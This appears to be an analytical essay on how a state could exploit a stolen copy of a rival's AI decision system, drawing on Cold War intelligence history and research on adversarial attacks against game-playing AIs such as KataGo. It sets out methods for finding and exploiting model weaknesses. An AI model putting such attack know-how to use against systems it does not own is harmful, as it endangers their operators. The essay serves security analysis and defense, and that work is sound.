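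Historians disagree about how close the Able Archer exercise came to causing a war. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Soviet and American records confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of the autumn exercises. In *War Scare* (2017), an exchange of letters, the archive's Nate Jones points to British intelligence officers who observed "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" to Able Archer. Margaret Thatcher was worried enough to ask her ministers how to reduce the danger of a Soviet overreaction.

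Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replied in the same exchange that Rupp's claim deserved "a good pinch of salt". Barrass accepts that many Soviet people were frightened, but argues that the leaders and generals closest to nuclear planning did not expect an attack during the exercise. Miles finds no evidence that Soviet leaders considered a preemptive strike. The Politburo dealt mostly with domestic matters at its next two meetings. Some air and missile forces did raise their readiness, but Miles attributes this to general caution, a Soviet holiday and a wish to show NATO that they were prepared.

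The evidence fits a widespread fear of surprise attack and a partial military alert better than it fits a leadership about to launch its missiles. If so, Rupp probably didn't prevent a nuclear war, though he may have eased tensions that week. He also wasn't Moscow's only source of reassurance. A former member of the Soviet General Staff recalled that officers listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications network and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. Monitoring NATO's actual system in this way can reveal a decision that no simulation would have predicted.

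The Stasi's files also show that good information can fail to reassure an adversary. Soviet and East German leaders knew that NATO's plans were defensive, but according to the Wilson Center, they continued to assume, even among themselves, that the plans might conceal a surprise attack. Schaefer and colleagues describe a similar reaction to NATO's crisis-management procedures, which were meant to give warning of an attack by the Soviet bloc. Agents at NATO headquarters had revealed the procedures in detail, but the intelligence services still concluded that NATO could use them to launch an attack.

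The way Moscow asked for information was part of the trouble. In 1981 the KGB began Project RYaN to detect preparations for a nuclear first strike. By the mid-1980s it had a list of 292 warning signs, some as ordinary as the use of the White House parking lot. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they didn't believe them, and that Moscow then became alarmed and demanded more. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that Soviet leaders didn't rely on it, so it may have done little harm that year. But an intelligence service could easily use a copy in the same way. If A's analysts have orders to look for signs of an attack, they can keep changing the scenario until the copy recommends one.

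## How could the side holding the copy exploit it?

A state that holds a copy of its rival's decision system could use it to find the largest provocation that draws no response, the rare situations in which the system makes a mistake, or the worst terms that the rival's negotiators would accept. States have long looked for these things by testing each other in the open. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew toward Soviet borders to make air-defense radars switch on, and Soviet fighters shot some of them down. A test like that gives one result, risks a fight and shows the rival what the testing state wants to know. With a copy, the state can run thousands of tests, paying only for the computing, without its rival finding out about any of them.

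### Stopping just short of a response

Suppose there are ten levels of provocation, from a few fishing boats in disputed waters (1) to a full blockade (10). B uses force against anything at or above a certain threshold, and A knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any level from 1 to 10. A gains points equal to the provocation's level if B doesn't respond, and loses 20 points if B does.

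Without a copy, even the fishing boats have a negative expected value for A. B responds to them one time in ten, so they are worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Level 5 is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.5. Any level *k* is worth −*k*(*k* + 10)/10, which is always negative, so A does nothing. With a perfect copy, A finds the threshold and stops one level below it, gaining between 0 and 9, and 4.5 on average. Neither case leads to fighting, so an outside observer might think that B's deterrent was working as well as before.

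A could also find the threshold by crossing it in reality. A would lose 20 by doing this, then gain 4.5 in each later crisis, so it would recover the loss within five crises if B left the threshold where it was. But B would have a good reason to move the threshold after an open test.

B's threshold may not be sharp, but A can benefit from a provocation without being certain that B won't respond. With these payoffs, A gains on average from a level-5 provocation if B responds less than 20% of the time, and from a level-9 provocation if B responds less than 31% of the time.

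Small errors in the copy don't protect B much either. If the copy gives a threshold one level too high half the time, A loses an average of 7.75 by stopping one level short of that reading (0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 20 = −7.75). But if A stops two levels short, it never provokes a response and still gains about 4 on average. B is safer if A doesn't know how large the copy's errors are, because A then can't tell how much margin to leave.

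A can also repeat a provocation it knows is safe. If B's system assesses each incident separately, A might send coast guard cutters a little closer to the island every month and end up with a blockade that B would have fought to prevent.

### Searching for rare mistakes

Suppose B's system makes a serious mistake in one situation out of 10,000, such as treating an invasion fleet as an exercise. The chance of not finding the mistake in *n* independent trials is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. Someone who could only watch real crises, at one a year, would need 30,000 years to see that many. At ten seconds per trial, the side holding the copy could run them in three and a half days on one computer, or in less than an hour on a hundred.

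B can run the same tests, but its job is harder because it must find every flaw, while A needs only one. If the system has 100 separate flaws of this size, and B runs 30,000 trials and fixes every flaw it finds, about five will remain. A then needs only about 6,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

These calculations assume that each trial is drawn independently and at random from a set of situations that contains the flaw. A thousand versions of one blockade aren't independent, and if the flaw concerns airspace, none of them will reveal it. A also has to recognize the mistake and then create the same situation in the real world, so a flaw that appears only when B's satellites fail during a typhoon is of little use to A.

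Random search is also slower than the alternatives. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automated search for settings in which a trained agent fails, without training an opponent. Most researchers instead train a second AI whose only goal is to beat the first. The result is an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing that defeats one particular system and may be weak against others.

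### Adversarial policies in games

In one game from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, which had never trained against anything like it, usually fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

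The attackers could play against the runner as often as they liked, but they couldn't see its weights. Training the adversary took less than 3% as many time steps as training the runner. The runner stayed the same throughout, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. A military that freezes its system to make it reliable also gives the holder of a copy a fixed target to train against.

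The method didn't always work. In sumo wrestling, adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims, and they did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to fool when they observe more things that the adversary controls. A comparison of two kinds of simulated robot is weak evidence for this, but if it is true in general, a decision system that reads radar, satellite images and news reports would be easier to fool, since A can influence what appears in all of them.

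These robots weren't very good at their games, so their weakness might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo much stronger than any human. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often this estimate dropped only one move before the capture.

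Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position they chose but had no direct access to its weights. State A would have at least this much access with a stolen copy. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that each move could take more than an hour on good home hardware.

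How well the attack transferred depended on who used it. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. But a Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Other people have since used it against several other programs. An automated attack developed on a surrogate might therefore fail against the real system, while a person who understands the general idea behind it might still succeed.

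KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the training. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, but with further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defenses and trained new adversaries against each one:

| Defense | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
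|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. But an attacker with access to the defended system can adapt to it, often with a small fraction of the computing the defender used for training. The 91% attack used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it took 6% of the computing used to train the system it beat.

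### Research since 2025

Newer research on other games has not produced a general defense. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each figure came from a single training run, but if the result holds up, B can't judge how exploitable its system is from its results in ordinary wargames. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that fighting-game agents trained against a range of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing their low kicks.

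Most of these games are zero-sum, but a crisis is not. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) is the exception, using a game in which two agents cooperate to collect coins. An adversary can ruin such a game by refusing to collect any, but that reveals nothing about its partner. The paper's method ruled out this sabotage, and the adversary still cut the reward from 240 to 4.6, because it had discovered that its partner expected the two of them to move around each other clockwise. Two navies that share a strait rely on similar habits, and A could use a copy to learn which of these habits B's system takes for granted.

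An attacker may not need to be the direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attack on an AI through a neutral third party. A defense designed to counter tampering with the AI's surroundings had no effect, and the researchers concluded that an effective defense would have to balance resisting attacks against performing the main task.

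Other results suggest that a faithful copy is much more useful than a rough one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defenses against 432 versions of an attack that distorts what an agent observes. The strongest 5% of attacks differed greatly from one defense to the next, so an attacker has to tune the attack to the exact target. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that an attacker trained against nine frozen language models learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had already found that attacks on one version of KataGo often failed against much earlier or later versions.

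### Why a crisis is harder to exploit than Go

In Go, the attacker knows the rules, sees the whole board and learns from a clear win or loss after every game. A's rehearsals don't end in a clear win or loss. If the copy recommends a protest, A still has to judge whether B's government would follow that advice and whether the outcome would be good for A.

Tricking B's decision system is riskier than tricking KataGo, because a mistake by B's system could be a missile launch, while a mistake by KataGo always helps its opponent. Suppose a confusing fleet movement makes B's system hesitate in 97 crises out of 100 and recommend an attack in the other three. If A gains 10 from hesitation and loses 1,000 from an attack, the trick's expected value to A is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000, or −20.3. A would lose on average even with a 97% success rate, which would be excellent in a board game.

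People are another safeguard. Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack on KataGo, and an experienced officer might notice an equally obvious trick that the software missed. But the officer would have to be watching the sea rather than the software's display, which might show 99% confidence until the last moment.

But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend. The programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with resisting attack. If defenses fail even there, they think robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended real situations. The games therefore show that a highly capable system can have serious flaws its owners haven't noticed, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a state could use such a flaw without starting a war.

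### Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, set out in May 2025. The doctrine calls for simultaneous attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include false radar and heat signatures, attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points, and attacks on computing power range from jamming to strikes on data centers.

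In a night exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, a commander filled the range with decoy guns and false signs of troops. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on them, revealed the positions of its own guns, and lost more than half of its firing units. The commander only had to know that the AI looked for guns, and didn't need a copy of it. But Chinese analysts also urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, which a copy would make much easier.

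The idea predates current models. In 2019 a Chinese military expert wrote that the side with better algorithms would predict the course of a battle and achieve "prevailing before battle starts" (The Washington Times, 2019). PLA Daily (2020) described breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems as normal in war, and warned that algorithms are fragile when fed poisoned data. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) proposed using such weaknesses to slow an opponent's kill chain. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveyed about 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. Some of them predicted that AI would find and attack weaknesses that people might not notice.

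Chinese writers worry about the same methods being used against China. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025, found concern about backdoors, cyberattacks and enemies using AI against the PLA. It found little attention to escalation risk, whereas Takagi found warnings about unintended first strikes and crises that move faster than political leaders can. The difference may come from the sources, since Takagi read a newspaper and the RAND team relied mainly on academic journals.

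The fear of being predicted is clearest in Taiwan. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei (張志威) warns that the PLA's AI wargames could accurately anticipate the island's plans for asymmetric defense, and recommends polluting the PLA's data and deceiving its models in return. All this is good evidence that the PLA intends to attack and deceive military AI, but not that it has copied anyone's decision system. Most of the published examples concern sensors and targeting, not decisions about war and peace.

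### Reading Japan's fallback position

A copy could also help A in negotiations. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B will accept any share at or above a secret minimum, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A can make one offer, and if B refuses, A gets nothing. Without a copy, A's best offer is 50, which B accepts half the time, so A averages 25. With a copy, A can learn B's minimum and offer exactly that. B always accepts, and A averages 50. B's average gain above its minimum falls from 12.5 to zero.

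American negotiators had a similar advantage at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. The United States opened by proposing that the American, British and Japanese battle fleets keep a ratio of 10:10:6. Japan wanted 7. The Black Chamber, a secret American codebreaking office run by Herbert Yardley, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. In late November it decoded an instruction to avoid a clash with the United States. The delegates were to try for 6.5 if they couldn't get 7, and if necessary they could accept 6 in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific.

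Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, held out for a ratio of 10:6, and Japan agreed to it in December. The treaty eventually allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan 315,000. A ratio of 10:7 would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, enough for one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

The United States gained those tons, but Japan benefited too. The United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, which was the condition in Japan's instructions. Japan also avoided a building race against a much richer country. Hughes had learned from the telegram how far Japan would go on the ratio and what it wanted in exchange.

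It is hard to say whether the codebreaking brought agreement sooner, though it more clearly affected the terms. Hughes had proposed 6 before anyone decoded the telegram and might have insisted on it anyway. Because he knew Japan's limit, he could refuse a compromise with less risk that the talks would collapse over a demand Japan couldn't meet. But a negotiator who didn't know the limit might have settled for 6.5 and finished earlier.

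The codebreaking also caused the United States trouble later. The State Department withdrew its funding from the Black Chamber in 1929, and in 1931 Yardley described its work in a book, *The American Black Chamber*. The Japanese government then strengthened its codes, and naval officers who had opposed the treaty from the start, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, could point out that the Americans had been reading Japan's instructions. At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. The book was probably a minor cause of the withdrawal, since Japan invaded Manchuria the year it appeared and the navy's opposition was much older.

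The telegrams were better than a copy in one respect, because they contained Japan's actual instructions for that conference. A copy of a negotiating model without its prompt might show how Japan usually bargained without revealing the fallback to 6.

### When could exploitation lead to a disarming first strike?

Most of these uses would win A a strip of sea, a few battles or better terms. A disarming first strike, which would destroy B's nuclear weapons before B could use them, is much harder, because even if A knew how B makes decisions, it would still have to destroy B's submarines. Jia and Wang (贾 and 王, 2020) argue in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War* that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers without affecting stability based on nuclear weapons. But PLA Daily warned the same year that AI leaves so little time to respond that states will be more tempted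 to strike first.

How A could exploit a copy depends on what protects B's weapons. Missiles in known silos may survive a large attack only if B launches them before A's warheads arrive. If A used a copy of B's warning system to find an attack that the system mistakes for a false alarm, A might destroy the missiles in the ground. Mobile launchers survive by hiding. A copy of the system that advises B's president wouldn't help A find them, but a copy of the software that chooses their hiding places might. If B hides 20 launchers among 200 possible sites, A must hit all 200 to be sure of destroying every launcher. If the copy narrows the list to 40 sites, A needs a fifth as many warheads.

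Submarines are the hardest case, and A needs sensors that can find them. The PLA is looking for such sensors. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese procurement requests for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea.

Even with good sensors, a strike could easily fail. With the payoffs from the earlier deterrence example, A gains by striking only if the chance of retaliation is below 9.1%. If B has five submarines at sea and always retaliates with whatever survives, A needs at least a 98% chance of destroying each one. At 90% per submarine, there is a 41% chance that at least one survives.

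A copy could make up for some of that shortfall. If it showed that B's system would recommend retaliation less than 22% of the time after such heavy losses, the overall chance of retaliation would fall below 9.1%. A would then gain on average from a strike that its sensors alone couldn't justify. But A would be relying on the least tested part of the copy, since no state has ever had to decide whether to retaliate after such losses. A would also have to assume that the submarine's crew would wait for the system's advice.

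## What changes if the copy is secret, suspected or openly known?

A can exploit B's system only as long as B keeps using it, which depends on what B believes about the copy. A may have a copy that B doesn't know about, or B may have discovered it. B may also fear a copy that A doesn't have. Or both states may be uncertain, because A can't tell how good its copy is and B only suspects that it exists.

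### A copy that B doesn't know about

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, examined a similar secret, a cyberattack on the command system of a nuclear force. Nuclear weapons deter partly because a state can show them off. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and knowing how many there were didn't enable the United States to stop them. But a cyberattack usually works only if it stays hidden, because a target that learns of the weakness can repair it.

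Suppose A has secretly broken the link between B's leaders and their missiles. A knows it doesn't need to back down, but B thinks its missiles still work, so it doesn't back down either. A can't warn B without losing the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and they expect it to make war more likely in a nuclear crisis.

Only part of the argument applies to a copy. B's missiles still work, and if B is going to stand firm, an accurate copy lets A learn this and back down, as in the game of Chicken. A secret copy is therefore likely to cause a war mainly when it is inaccurate, or when A uses it to plan an attack that B's system would mishandle. In the second case the commitment problem returns, because B overestimates its own defenses and A can't tell B that it does.

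During the crisis, B sees only that A has become bolder. B might give way if it concludes that A cares more about the island than it had thought, or prepare for war if it concludes that A is reckless. A's allies might be puzzled too. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that allies who don't know why their protector is so confident may take measures of their own.

A has to keep the copy secret in peacetime, so few people can check its forecasts. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified war games in which many players know nothing about the secret capabilities and have to trust that they work. One American wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) adds that a secret weapon may perform badly if nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions.

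### The Walker spy ring

The Soviet Union had secret access to the US Navy's communications for about 17 years. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer, took the next month's settings for an American cipher machine to the Soviet embassy in Washington. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2010) reports that in January 1968 he delivered settings for a newer machine, the KW-7, and that later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board. The Soviets needed both the machine and its settings, much as someone with a model's stolen weights also needs the prompt. Walker retired in 1976 but kept passing on material from a friend in the navy, Jerry Whitworth, and later from his son.

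Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who briefly defected in 1985, said that Walker had enabled the Soviets to decipher more than a million messages. That is more than 160 a day, according to a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. According to a thesis by Laura Heath, quoted in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, one of the compromised systems carried all the navy's operational orders to ships at sea. Walker later maintained that he had mostly supplied old settings and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. Few commentators are likely to believe this. But even old messages would have shown how American commanders responded to events, which is what a state needs to know to build a surrogate.

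The clearest use of the material was in designing Soviet forces. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. In the *International Security* podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), the political scientist Austin Long says that Walker's ring exposed the tracking. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them. Walker may not have been the only cause, since Holmes notes that operating near home also suited a longstanding Soviet preference for defense. The change probably helped crisis stability, because it made the Soviet second strike more secure.

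The evidence of other uses is weaker. Soviet intelligence ships began to turn up at exactly the right time and place to watch American exercises, and Soviet forces reacted with unexpected calm to American operations near their coasts. If Soviet officers had read the orders, they may have known that no attack was coming, in which case Walker, like Topaz, may have made a clash less likely. The 1989 article also raises the possibility that Moscow warned North Vietnam about the American raid on the Son Tay prison camp, which the rescuers found empty, but gives no evidence of this. None of these accounts links a Soviet decision in a crisis to a deciphered message.

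The US Navy didn't discover the ring from any of these signs. Richard Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, suspected from the early 1970s that something was wrong but had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Replacing the cipher systems worldwide would also have been enormously expensive. Walker's former wife went to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her recommended no follow-up, and the case might have ended if a supervisor hadn't noticed the report in a routine check of old files.

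The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that all the American military services then began to assess which communications the Soviets might have read. The navy also introduced new cryptographic material and procedures. A month after the arrests, the navy's top officer said that the navy had the problem "bounded", but Yurchenko's account that August suggested that it did not.

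### How quickly a copy loses its value

Walker's handlers had little reason to hurry, because the ring could supply new settings when the old ones expired. But if A copies B's model only once, the copy is accurate only until B changes the model. British codebreakers had this problem in early 1942, when the German navy gave its U-boats a new version of the Enigma cipher machine, apparently as a routine upgrade. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain couldn't read the U-boats' messages for the next ten months.

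A may act early if it expects B to update its model. Suppose A can gain 4 by using its copy today, or 10 by waiting six months until its fleet is ready, but only if the copy still works by then. If it doesn't, A will do nothing and gain nothing. If B has a 10% chance of replacing its model each month, the copy has a 53% chance of lasting six months. Waiting then gains A 5.3 on average, so A waits. If the chance is 20% a month, the copy has only a 26% chance of lasting and waiting gains 2.6 on average, so A acts now. Acting now is the better choice once the monthly chance exceeds about 14%.

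B can therefore prompt A to attack sooner by updating more often, even though each update makes A's copy less useful. Announcing the date of the next update could be worse, because A would know how long it had. But if B updated every few days, A might not have time to finish its rehearsals and plan an attack.

Some of what A learns from the copy will still be true after B replaces its model. If the copy tolerates fishing boats because B's government doesn't think they are worth a fight, the next model will probably tolerate them too. But if a software flaw makes the copy mistake an invasion fleet for an exercise, the next model may not have that flaw. The pressure to act early is therefore strongest when A has found a software flaw, which is also the kind of discovery most likely to make a surprise attack look attractive.

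### Whether to reveal the copy

If A expects to lose the copy anyway, it might try to benefit from it by telling B. It could say that it knows B won't fight for the island, or that its rehearsals have convinced it that B isn't planning an attack. B would have reason to doubt either statement, since A could say the same without a copy. A could prove it has one by giving B a list of questions and the answers that B's own model would give. B could check the list in an afternoon and would then change the model, but if A says nothing, the copy can't deter B.

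Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that secrecy isn't always the best choice. States are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival would have trouble countering it. Their earlier article gives examples of both concealing and revealing. In one, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and Soviet air-defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change in their procedures.

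By contrast, the United States kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged program of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, partly by using computer-simulated voices to give false orders. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. (Canopy Wing leaked anyway, and what we know about it comes from East German intelligence.)

By Green and Long's criteria, A should usually hide its copy, because it probably has only one and B may be able to switch to another model quickly. A would have more reason to reveal it if B's forces had built years of training and procedures around the model, or if A had a spy who could steal the next version.

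Even then, A has to make its gains last. Long says in the podcast that a state gets little from revealing a capability in a crisis unless it can lock in the result, because the rival can fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. A treaty can help, as the Washington naval treaty did after the United States secretly read Japan's telegrams.

Reassurance has a similar problem. If A says it is calm because it has read B's system, B will change the system, and A will have less reason to be calm. A might do better to pull back its forces without explaining why.

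A could also reveal what it knows but hide how it knows. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. A could pretend that a spy had revealed B's plans, and B might then hunt for the spy and leave its model unchanged. During the Second World War, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German U-boats, repeatedly suspected that the Allies were reading his messages, but German intelligence assured him that the ciphers were secure and looked for spies. The British encouraged this mistake by requiring a plausible cover story for any operation based on a deciphered message.

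### If B finds out, or thinks it has

A state that knows it is being simulated can benefit by making its decision system firmer, but only if the other side sees the change. Suppose A has stolen a copy of B's system, and the copy shows that B will tolerate up to five coast guard cutters near the island. During the crisis, B learns of the theft and secretly lowers the limit to two. A sends four cutters, expecting a protest, and B opens fire. If B had announced the new limit, A would probably have sent fewer.

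Gartzke and Lindsay expect that discovering a breach will damage relations even if the target repairs it, because the target has learned that its rival is hostile. If the target can't repair the breach in time, it may give way or attack while it still can. A copy should put less pressure on B to attack than a breach that threatens to disable B's weapons, because a copy leaves B able to fight.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people respond to this kind of threat. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong rival. In a milder crisis, the rival stirred up an uprising and moved security forces into a disputed region. In a severe one, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. They told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a cyberattack that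 would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. They told others that the rival had such an attack against them, and told the rest both or neither.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only we can attack their system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can attack the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |
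| Only they can attack ours | 28% | 0% |

The teams that could only be attacked never used nuclear weapons. In those teams, 60% of players in the milder crisis and 48% in the severe one said their vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. The teams that could attack were more aggressive. But only about ten teams (9%) used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis, so the percentages in the last column depend on few decisions. The teams also had no live opponent.

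Some vulnerable teams made a dangerous change by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell its rival. If ten commanders have this authority, and each has an independent 1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will.

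Those teams feared that a cyberattack would cut off their leaders, whereas B's reason to delegate is that A has copied its central system but not its local commanders. B might also respond faster, hoping to act before A can finish a new round of rehearsals. Either change would make B harder for A to predict, but would also make B's forces harder for its own leaders to control.

B might do all this even if A has no copy. A's denial wouldn't settle the matter, because A would deny having a copy either way. A might even encourage the fear, in the hope that B will make concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that this kind of bluff could instead push the target into attacking first. In peacetime, B might pay to replace a system that nobody has copied, and A, seeing unexplained changes in how B's forces operate, might suspect that B is preparing for war.

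The U-boat and Walker cases suggest that states are slow to believe that a rival has read their secrets. The German service that investigated the suspected leaks was also responsible for the ciphers, so it had a reason not to find fault with them. But these cases are famous because the leaks were real, and historians would pay much less attention to a navy that replaced its ciphers because of a false alarm.

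### When neither side is sure

A may have only a surrogate of unknown quality, while B has heard a rumor that some of its files are missing, which leaves both sides uncertain. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, says that uncertainty about cyberattacks made players anxious, slow and restrained, and that their confidence in their own cyberattacks was more dangerous. Schneider had expected uncertainty to make war more likely, as many scholars would.

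If that is also true of copies, two unsure states may act much as they would if there were no copy, because A can't rely on its forecasts and B can't assume A is ignorant. In peacetime, A would probably spend more on spying to improve its surrogate, and B would spend more on changing its system. Each might take the other's efforts as a sign of hostility.

B could be in more danger if it starts to doubt its own system during a crisis. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit trust in data. As a young officer in South Korea, Schneider watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack, and learned from a more experienced colleague to ignore one unreliable set of sensors and believe the rest. An officer today has data from many more sensors to judge, and might have to believe all of it or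 none of it. If B's commanders think A has rehearsed against their system, they may be unable to tell good advice from advice A has manipulated.

### Would leaders risk a war because of a copy?

Whether the copy is secret, suspected or openly known may not matter much, because leaders are cautious and rarely stake a war on one intelligence source. Soviet leaders had NATO's detailed defensive plans and still didn't trust them. Leaders that suspicious would probably doubt a copy that predicted B wouldn't resist. The wargame also offers some evidence of caution. In its milder crisis, 55% of the teams that had a cyberattack when their opponents didn't held it back, although the researchers had told them they might not have it for long.

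In the severe crisis, 82% of the teams that had the cyberattack used it. More than 30% of the teams without one included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans called for attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, 39 relied on the cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack. Taking this risk is much easier in a game than in office, but the results show that people will build a plan around one secret advantage.

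Leaders also need less confidence for smaller steps. In the original blockade example, A needed to be only 80% sure that B wouldn't resist. If A's loss from resistance were 1,000 instead of 40, A would need to be 99% sure. A leader who would never rely on a copy to launch a disarming strike might still rely on one to send four cutters, which could also start a war.

Secrecy could also hide how much a leader relies on the copy. If the navy, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service all base their forecasts on it but can't mention it in their reports, the leader will see three forecasts that agree, with nothing in the reports to show that they share a source.

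## How can a state protect a system that may be copied, and at what cost?

B usually can't tell whether A has a copy of its decision system, so its defenses have to work either way. B can make the weights harder to steal, change the system so often that a stolen copy goes out of date, leave some choices to chance or to people, or plant false copies for A to find. All of these make B harder to predict, which protects it from exploitation but can also lead A to doubt a threat that B would carry out.

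### Securing the weights

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
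|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
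| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

If each layer had a 50% chance of stopping an intruder, two layers would let through 25% of attacks and eight would let through 0.4%. This assumes the layers fail independently, but a bribed administrator might get past several at once. RAND also warns that strength in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as a forgotten backup on a less secure server. An attacker can also keep trying. If B's defenses stop 99% of attacks and B faces 20 a year, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one succeeds.

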